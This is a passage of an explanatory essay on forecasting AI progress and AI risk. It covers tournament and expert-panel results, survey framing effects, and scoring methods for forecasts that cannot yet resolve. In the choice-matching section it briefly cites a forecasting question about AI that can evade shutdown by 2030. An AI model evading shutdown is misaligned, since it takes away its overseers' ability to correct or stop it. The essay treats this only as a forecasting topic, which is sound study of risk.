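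Part of the disagreement is about when AI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction if AGI exists by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Among those who answered, the experts' original estimate of the risk by 2100 was nine times the superforecasters' (2% against 0.225%). Assuming AGI by 2070, the ratio fell to six for extinction by 2100 (6% against 1%) and a little over two for extinction by 2200 (7% against 3%). Only about 20 experts answered, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the pattern resembles the earlier finding that sceptics and concerned participants disagree less about risk over a thousand years than over one century.

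### The first 38 results

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
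|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The four results are far from independent, because the same improvement in language models underlies all of them. Someone who treats them as a single surprise should favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would give about 65 to 1.

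Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experts' lead on AI did not carry over partly because they did worse on climate technology. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts had also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, almost twice the superforecasters' figure, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

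Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule either.

This is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it sounds. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening each year. Someone who says 0% every year gets a perfect Brier score of 0 in each year without the event, while someone who correctly says 5% gets 0.0025. The second forecaster scores better only if the scored period includes the event. Many of the tournament's questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A takeoff would break the trend, and neither rule could predict that.

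### What the missing correlation means

The Forecasting Research Institute then compared participants' accuracy with their beliefs about risk in 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant.

With 38 questions, the study could easily have missed a real link between forecasting skill and belief about AI risk. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3 and luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in scores. Scores would then correlate with skill at √0.25 = 0.5, and the expected correlation between scores and belief would be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. With 169 participants the margin of error is also about 0.15, so a study of this size would miss the link about half the time. The participants were also mostly good forecasters, and a narrow range of skill makes a link with belief harder to detect. The institute gave some of the questions to educated members of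 the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The result is still evidence against a strong link, in either direction, between forecasting accuracy and risk estimates. A reader of the institute's earlier study had argued that if the concerned group could not persuade people with good forecasting records, its argument was probably wrong. This reasoning assumes that accurate forecasters are more sceptical than inaccurate ones, and in the tournament they were not. A worried expert could argue instead that the group with the higher risk estimates forecast better on AI alone, but the four AI results concern how fast AI improves, and someone can predict that correctly and still be wrong about whether AI will kill anyone.

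More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. Even a clear winner in 2030 would have shown skill over only eight years, while the disputed forecasts run for nearly eighty.

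### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Evidence about forecasting skill over such periods is scarce. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but the forecasts looked less than a year ahead.

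Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at older forecasts that had run for at least ten years and concluded that very little could be learned from them. Many were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources available for checking it counted people from 15. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare their forecasts with. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known forecasting exercises had gone back to check how accurate they were.

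The best evidence comes from a side project started in 1988 and extended in 1997 by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments popularized the idea of superforecasters. Participants judged how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they also judged whether particular borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers once 25 years had passed, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

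Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than other participants, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. When they gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so their advantage did not come only from raising more alarms. The specialists also beat a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in borders and secession had no such advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors about borders grew 2.5 times as fast as errors about proliferation.

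Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The whole result on proliferation depends on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that changed status. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, unlike AI, to give forecasters a fair chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions. The study makes it hard to claim that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead, but it cannot show whether AI is more like proliferation, where the candidates are few and known, or more like borders.

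In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance of nuclear war, which is the study's closest equivalent to a question about existential risk.

| Nuclear weapon used in combat within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists have scored better so far, because there has been no such war. But their forecasts for 2047 and 2097 are almost the same as everyone else's, so knowing who did better does not help estimate the risk. Some of that agreement may come from poor arithmetic. If the annual hazard stayed constant, an 18% risk over 25 years would grow to 55% over a century, and 11% would grow to 37%. The non-specialists' figure rises much less, and Tetlock and colleagues found in their other questions that people tend to stay too close to their first estimate as the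 period gets longer.

The specialists' better scores also depend on the fact that no nuclear war broke out between 1997 and 2007. If one had, their average logarithmic penalty would have been 3.21, against 2.63 for the others. Low forecasts of extinction from AI will likewise score well as long as no extinction occurs.

### The LEAP panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute plans to question the same people every month for three years, so that any change in the results reflects people changing their minds rather than different people answering. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first waves, with 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part.

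Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A chart of only the experts' best guesses therefore leaves out about half of the variation. If the experts' central dates have a standard deviation of 10 years, and each expert's own forecast also has a standard deviation of 10 years, the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 years.

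One question described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The moderate scenario falls in between. The descriptions were too broad for an exact test, so panelists predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match. The institute first presented the answers as probabilities, but after readers objected, it corrected the report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. The corrected result is that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

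An expected share of votes can differ greatly from a probability. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and thinks that 90% of the panel would call progress rapid if it was and 1% would if it was not. The expected share is 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.01, or 23%. Another expert is sure that AI in 2030 will be an awkward mixture, which 23% of the panel will call rapid. Both experts answer 23%, though the second sees no chance that a majority will choose the rapid scenario. Critics also pointed out that panelists had to choose one of the three scenarios, so anyone who expected less than a capable assistant still had to vote for slow progress.

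In the spring of 2026, the panel used a similar device for AGI, asking whether more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that it exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system is compared with human performance in 2025, and running it can cost at most five times as much as human labour.

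The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it isn't the experts' overall forecast. Multiplying their 80% by the 50% conditional chance of arrival by 2050 gives an overall chance of 40% by that year. The overall chance passes 50% around 2057.

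A vote avoids the need to test an AI in hundreds of occupations, but it makes the forecast partly about future opinion. Two people who agree about what AI will do in 2040 could still give different dates because one expects experts to be slow to admit it. The institute also planned the panel for three years, so someone would have to keep it running for decades before it could vote on most of these dates.

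The AGI question was new, so we can't tell from it whether timelines have moved. The institute repeated only one question from 2025, about how important AI will be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's forecasts barely changed, though about 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

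For the next wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years. One estimate assumes slow progress up to 2030, and the other assumes rapid progress.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
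| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 23% is a share of votes rather than a probability, so it can't be used to combine these conditional forecasts into one overall risk. The forecasts also depend a lot on who counts as an expert. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave the same kind of catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100 without assuming rapid progress, while LEAP's broader group gave it a lower chance even when assuming rapid progress.

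Superforecasters sometimes rate AI risks higher than experts do. They gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, against 62% for experts and 35% for the public. In the tournament, however, superforecasters thought extinction far less likely than experts did. If the same is true in LEAP, the two groups disagree mainly about whether harm can become unlimited, and a first serious accident would do little to show which group is right.

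This wave also gave an early example of how much a resolution rule can matter. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a later wave, which asked about benefits such as longer lives.

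### How wording and definitions move the dates

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys. The largest known framing effect comes from AI Impacts, which has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers described full automation in two ways. It asked some when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. It asked others when every occupation could be fully automated, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation is mostly a collection of tasks.

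A year earlier the same two questions had produced 2060 and 2164. The wording therefore mattered much more than the intervening year, which included the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also found that researchers gave later dates when it named the years and asked for probabilities than when it named the probabilities and asked for years. A forecaster can therefore cite the same survey as expert support for either an early or a late AGI. It is safer to compare answers to the same wording over time.

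The effect of respondent selection is clearest in an older survey. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) told respondents to assume that AI had reached roughly human level, then asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30. The medians were 10% and 75%. But the 30-year median was 90% among people at an AGI conference and 50% among the most cited AI researchers. The choice of average also matters, since the overall means were 19% for 2 years and 62% for 30.

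Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI whose definitions have stayed fixed while the technology has changed. The one about "weakly general" AI requires a single system that passes a Turing test, does well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns to play an old video game. The harder one requires, among other things, a longer Turing test, strong exam and programming results, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. In Metaculus's July 2026 list of AGI questions, the median forecast was August 2028 for the weaker version and October 2032 for the harder one.

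During 2025 the first median had been around 2027, and at the start of that year the second was about 2031. Both dates had therefore moved later while AI was passing one benchmark after another. AI was always likely to meet the exam and programming criteria in these definitions first, so meeting them is little evidence of when it will meet the rest. The date now depends largely on robotics and on whether anyone runs the required tests. Someone could expect AI to automate all AI research in 2028 and still give 2032 for the harder question.

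### Whether forecasters are still too slow

Some of the panel's short-range forecasts can now be checked. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, compares several with events. He had expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most panelists expected. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it had reached $100 billion by July.

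Todd says he erred partly because he didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles at a steady pace, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* offers two explanations for misses like these. One is that forecasters made a single mistake about the pace of AI, which shows up in every question because AI's abilities improve together. If so, since even good forecasters are sometimes wrong, nobody should expect the same misses over the next few years. The other is that their usual method, which starts from historical base rates and adjusts a little, works badly for AI. AI systems that forecast as well as the best humans on ordinary questions have the same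 problem. In the summer of 2026, they and the top human forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof.

The two explanations imply different forecasts after the misses became known. In the spring of 2026, the median LEAP expert expected the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, on METR's measure, to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts' median date for reaching 8 hours was 2030. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every 7 months. Growing from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.2 more doublings, for which the experts allowed at least three years, or about 29 months each. Some of them may have doubted that METR's tasks could measure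 an 8-hour horizon. Otherwise they were predicting an abrupt slowdown just after progress had repeatedly been faster than forecast, which fits the second explanation better. Superforecasters, who had been further off in the 2022 tournament, gave 2028 as the date for reaching 8 hours.

Taking the median of many forecasts cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors they share. LEAP can show how widely its panelists' beliefs vary and how they change, but their forecasts would be just as close together if they were all wrong in the same way as if they were all right.

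The panels underestimated how fast AI would improve, but their forecasts about the economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. Flat growth figures fit both Yudkowsky's view of a fast takeoff and Narayanan and Kapoor's view of slow adoption, so the panels' mistakes about capability give no reason to prefer either.

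## Scoring forecasts that cannot yet be settled

LEAP's panelists can learn within months whether their forecasts of METR's time horizons were right, but they will not live to see their forecasts for 2100 resolved. A prize paid that late gives them little reason to work on the question, because at 5% interest, $100 payable in 2100 is worth about $2.70 today. No one could collect a prize for correctly forecasting extinction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) compares this to asking someone how likely a firm is to go bankrupt when the firm can pay them only if it survives.

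Organisers could ask people what they think and pay everyone the same. Most people would probably answer honestly, but they would have no reason to spend days on research first.

Badly designed prizes can also discourage honest forecasts on questions that resolve soon. Suppose 100 people all believe an event is 70% likely, and a platform gives one prize for the best Brier score. If everyone says 70%, they share the prize. Someone who says 100% instead has a 70% chance of winning it outright, even though her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30. A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if payment rises in step with improvements in the score, which isn't the case when only the top few forecasters win prizes.

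### Paying people to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to pay forecasters for effort without waiting for the outcome. Organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two groups that cannot communicate with each other. Members of a group can share research and arguments, but each submits their own forecast. The organisers then pay each forecaster according to the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median. If that median is 3%, a forecast of 5% is 2 points away and has a penalty of 4, while a forecast of 10% has a penalty of 49.

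A forecaster who cares only about the prize should report what she expects the other group's median to be. This is an honest forecast only if she expects the other group to agree with her on average. In a simplified version of the model that Karger and colleagues use, she also cares about being right, and her best forecast is

(*α* × her own estimate + *π* × the average she expects from others) / (*α* + *π*),

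where *α* is the weight she gives to the truth and *π* is the size of the prize. They assume that everyone's information is unbiased, so she expects the others' average to match her own estimate. The two terms are then equal and honesty is best. A bigger prize also makes more research worthwhile.

But the prize money that encourages effort also encourages her to hide her disagreement. Suppose she believes the risk is 10% and expects the others to say 2%. She should report 6% if *α* and *π* are equal, and 2.8% if the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth.

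### Why lazy agreement is possible

To illustrate another problem, Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three give the same number and nothing otherwise. Agreeing on any of these numbers is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer alone.

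Karger and colleagues remove the lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always does serious work and that Bob and Charlie know at least one person will. They also assume that the prize is worth the effort and that everyone expects serious work to lead to the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too.

Anna has this much influence because everyone loses the prize if a single answer differs. Under the payment rule that Karger and colleagues recommend in practice, forecasters only have to be close to a median, which one careful person in a group of 50 hardly moves, so the organisers need many people like Anna. The assumption that serious work leads forecasters to the same number is also doubtful for AI. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the sceptics and the concerned group were almost as far apart after eight weeks of work as before.

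### Facts that only one person knows

A forecaster who has read an important article in an uncommon language may ignore it if she thinks the other group has missed it. Karger and colleagues reply that a large group is unlikely to miss it. If each of 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

This figure depends heavily on the 50 people being independent. If they follow the same few sources and amount to only five independent readers, the chance that they all miss the article is 0.9^5, or 59%. The figure also changes if half of such facts are impossible for them to find and each person has a 20% chance of finding any one of the rest. Each person's average chance is still 10%, but all 50 will miss a fact about half the time.

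An opponent who finds the article must also convince many others in her group before their median moves much. Karger and colleagues rely on free discussion within each group for this. That could work for a published article, but an AI company's employee who has seen an unreleased model may not be allowed to tell anyone about it. If she expects nobody in the other group to know about the model, the prize encourages her to forecast as if she didn't know either.

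Lehmann gives a simpler example from a game in which two players win by giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because her partner probably won't be so specific.

### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive in June 2021 with ten questions that would resolve at the end of the month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for being close to the actual outcomes, and another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The control group could win the same amount in a lottery. The table gives errors in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, so lower numbers are better.

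| Group | People | Median error | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy incentive | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Scored on superforecasters' forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

Both incentives improved accuracy. The difference between them was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.40), but with standard errors of about 0.05 for each group, the true gap could be as large as 0.15, which is most of the 0.19 gained by scoring people on outcomes. With simple averages instead of medians, reciprocal scoring achieved two thirds of the improvement from outcome scoring.

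A second measure covered each person's estimates from their 5th to their 95th percentile. On this measure, the people scored on outcomes did significantly better (*p* = 0.03). But it adds up the squared distance of every estimate from the truth, which favours narrow ranges even when a wide one reflects the person's actual uncertainty, so the result is poor evidence against reciprocal scoring.

The larger problem is that nobody in this experiment had to predict the forecasts of their equals. The instructions described superforecasters as very accurate and told participants that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. As Lehmann points out, people who believe this have more reason to be honest than people predicting a group no better than themselves. The experiment shows that a trusted panel's forecasts can stand in for the outcome on short-range questions, but it does not test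 what happens when forecasters think the panel is wrong.

The second study did use two equal teams. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. Ordinary scoring cannot handle the policy questions, because nobody can observe what an untried policy would have done. The teams largely agreed on which policies would save the most lives, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They favoured a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they expected to save over 40,000 lives. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to save almost no lives that year.

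Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low place given to a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but it found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders. The forecasts of total deaths can be checked against the actual figures, and they were too low. The combined median for 2020 was about 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died, an error more than twice the number of lives the forecasters expected the best bundle to save. For 2021 they gave a median of about 110,000 and only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Two separate teams can therefore agree closely about policies even when the forecasters as a whole badly underestimate deaths.

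In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They estimated the average difference at only 15%. Four of the 19 thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they might have information that the other team lacked. Seven had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate. The theory predicts these problems, though they seem to have been small here.

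### What the existential risk tournament found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring on a larger scale. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that most of the prize money rewarded things other than predicting extinction, such as persuading other participants, predicting smaller disasters and guessing what others would forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the bonuses as a test of whether good arguments and accurate guesses about others' forecasts are early signs of reliable long-range forecasts.

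In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about its long-range risks. Reciprocal scoring would therefore give these participants lower scores. They also made extreme forecasts for long horizons but not for short ones. Karger and colleagues think this pattern fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of embarrassment. It also fits a sincere belief that most of the danger comes later.

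The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between beliefs about risk and accuracy on resolved questions. Misjudging other people's opinions may be a sign of poor judgment in general, but marking down the worried participants for it would penalise them for a weakness that had not appeared in their other forecasts. They may have expected their arguments to persuade more people than they did.

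The evidence for reciprocal scoring is better when it is used as a general test of talent. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* finds that researchers can identify talented forecasters before any event resolves, by how similar their forecasts are to those of their peers. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article in the newsletter Telling the Future, adds that such scores evaluate forecasters almost as well as scores based on actual results. This works when the crowd is fairly accurate, because forecasts close to the crowd's are then also close to the truth, but nobody knows whether the crowd's forecasts for 2100 are accurate.

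### Rewards for an unpopular answer

In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that can reward minority views. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each possible answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of a panel say that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, when the panelists had predicted 15%. Those people score ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69. The other 70% score ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19, because the panelists had predicted 85%.

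This works in theory because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think, so people with an unusual view should expect it to be more common than other people do. But the proof assumes that everyone started from the same beliefs and differs only in what they have learned since. It also assumes a large group and a fixed list of answers.

Most experiments haven't really tested this method. Lehmann notes that researchers usually just tell people that honest answers will earn the most, without explaining how the scoring works. This assurance is effective by itself. In one experiment, people donating real money gave 44% of their earnings, while people answering a hypothetical question said they would give 77%. A third group, who received the assurance before answering the hypothetical question, said 47%. But the assurance may be false, since honesty earns the most only if everyone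 else is honest and the method's other assumptions hold.

Choice-matching, a related method, ties the distant question to one that will resolve. A forecaster chooses a range for the distant risk, and her pay depends partly on how well other people who chose the same range do on the nearer question. The nearer question could be METR's on AI that can evade shutdown by 2030, to which the median sceptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 25%. Someone who thinks the probability is 25% expects a Brier penalty of 0.19 for a group that forecasts 25% and 0.25 for a group that forecasts 1%, so she should join the concerned group. A sceptic who thinks it is 1% expects 0.07 for the concerned group and 0.01 for the sceptics, so he should join the sceptics.

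Unlike reciprocal scoring, choice-matching doesn't require either forecaster to move towards the majority. It fails for someone whose views don't come in the usual combination, such as a person who thinks the METR finding unlikely by 2030 but a catastrophe likely by 2100. She can expect a better score if she joins the sceptics and misreports her long-range view. A test of choice-matching in Warsaw paired a question about paying for solar panels with one about donating to reforestation. Only 54% of respondents thought the two went together, and 25% thought they went in opposite directions.

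### Markets that settle themselves

In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the event with a later forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast, add what they know and report a probability. After each report, the market closes with some small fixed probability. The last person's forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If the previous forecast was *p*, a forecaster who changes it to *q* earns

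*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)),

where *r* is the final forecast. This is the improvement in the logarithmic score that she would expect if *r* were the true probability. (Cross-entropy is the name for the expected penalty, so she is paid for reducing it.) Suppose she raises the forecast from 10% to 20%. If the market closes at 25%, she earns 0.085. If it closes at 5%, she loses 0.077.

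Paying for agreement gives a forecaster a reason to exaggerate, because she gains by pushing the final forecaster towards certainty. Two people who agree on 90% each get a logarithmic score of −0.33, compared with −0.69 if they agree on 50%. To prevent this, Srinivasan and colleagues pay the last *k* forecasters a flat fee, so that everyone whose pay depends on the final forecast has at least *k* people after her. Those people's own information outweighs whatever she did to mislead them. Because the closing time is random, nobody knows in advance that they will be among the last.

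Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, if five conditions hold:

- Forecasters are fully rational, don't mind risk and know this about each other.
- They share the same starting beliefs.
- Each different piece of information would lead to a different forecast.
- Their pieces of information are independent of each other, given the true answer.
- Every forecaster knows something useful, but nobody has overwhelming evidence.

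If everyone repeats the same number without thinking, nobody earns anything, because nobody has improved on the previous forecast. This makes lazy agreement less attractive than in the game with Anna, Bob and Charlie.

The required *k* can be large when evidence is weak. If each forecaster has one clue that points the right way 60% of the time, then by Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, about 150 later forecasters are enough to keep the final forecast she expects within one percentage point of her own belief, whatever she reports. With clues that are right 70% of the time, 45 are enough. These figures also assume that the clues are independent, but people who forecast AI risk mostly read the same papers and arguments. The condition that forecasters share starting beliefs fits AI even less well, because the sceptics and the concerned group began with opposite ideas about whether survival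 or extinction needs explaining.

### Manipulation and the missing experiments

Some people might want to change a published risk estimate more than they want the prize. In an ordinary market, other traders can profit by correcting the estimate, because the outcome will eventually prove the manipulators wrong. In a self-resolving market, traders profit from correcting it only if the final forecaster is honest. If 5 of 50 forecasters are manipulators, there is a 10% chance that the final forecaster is one of them.

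The damage can spread beyond that 10%. Suppose the manipulators always say 90%, and the honest view is 5%. A forecaster who expects everyone but the manipulators to be honest should expect a final forecast of 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 5 = 13.5%, so reporting 13.5% is most profitable for her. But if the other non-manipulators reason the same way and also report 13.5%, the expected final forecast rises to about 21%. If the non-manipulators care only about money, the only stable answer is 90%. If another tenth of the forecasters always say 5%, even when it loses them money, the stable answer is 47.5%. In this simplified case, the result depends on the balance between manipulators and people who will report honestly even at a loss, though most forecasters are in neither group.

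Srinivasan and colleagues say that their market still needs testing with real people. The nearest experiments, which Lehmann reviews, give mixed results. In a repeated game where people were paid for matching each other's reports, players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that earned more. People paid a fixed wage were more honest. But the game was unusually easy to manipulate and honesty took no effort, so the fixed wage looked better than it would on a hard forecasting problem.

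In another experiment, extra work did lead to more accurate answers. Participants had to identify the right one of two boxes, and could do extra unpaid work to see a marble drawn from it. People betting on the true answer did the most extra work, people betting on each other's answers did less, and people paid a flat fee did the least. A further study found that scoring people against a combined forecast improved their accuracy on unlikely events about as much as scoring them on the outcomes. That is encouraging for questions about catastrophe, though researchers could check the events in that study.

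In one market, psychologists bet on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. The results were taking too long, so the organisers settled the bets at the closing prices. Nobody objected, and the market's forecasts eventually proved right for about 75% of the findings. But the participants had expected real results to settle their bets, so this doesn't show how they would have traded if they had known the closing prices would be used.

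### Checking forecasts against each other

Logical consistency is the only test described here that needs neither an outcome nor another forecaster. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies it to AI models. Each check uses logically related questions whose forecasts must obey a rule, and a formula measures how badly they break it. In the simplest check, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1.

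Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 and, when asked separately, an 85% chance that it doesn't. The two should sum to 100% but sum to 105%, a violation of 5 points. If she bets on these beliefs, she will pay 20 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the catastrophe happens and 85 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost her $1.05 and return $1 whatever happens.

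Checks on conditional forecasts are more useful for takeoff. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance by 2070, and extinction by 2100 a 10% chance if AGI arrives by 2070, must put the overall chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% or more. If she says 2%, we can tell before 2100 that at least one of her three numbers is wrong. The 69-year gap between the answers to AI Impacts' two questions about full automation is a similar inconsistency, but different people answered the two questions, so it doesn't prove that any one of them was inconsistent.

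Consistency is only a minimum requirement for a good forecast. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and a worried expert who puts it at 25% can both pass every check. A careful forecaster can also pass by calculating some answers from others, which makes her forecasts more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. The checks are still useful because a failed one identifies a definite mistake.

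### One question under each method

In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of people by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 12% and has to predict the answers of, or trade with, a group she expects to say about 2%. In the two methods that need fixed answers, she can choose "above 5%" or "5% or below".

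| Method | Her most profitable answer |
|---|---|
| Scoring on the outcome | 12%, if anyone is there to pay her |
| Reciprocal scoring | About 2% |
| Bayesian truth serum | "Above 5%", if she expects that answer to be surprisingly common |
| Choice-matching | "Above 5%", if she trusts that group's near-term forecasts more |
| Self-resolving market | Wherever she expects the last forecaster to end up |
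| Consistency checks | Any figure that fits her other forecasts |

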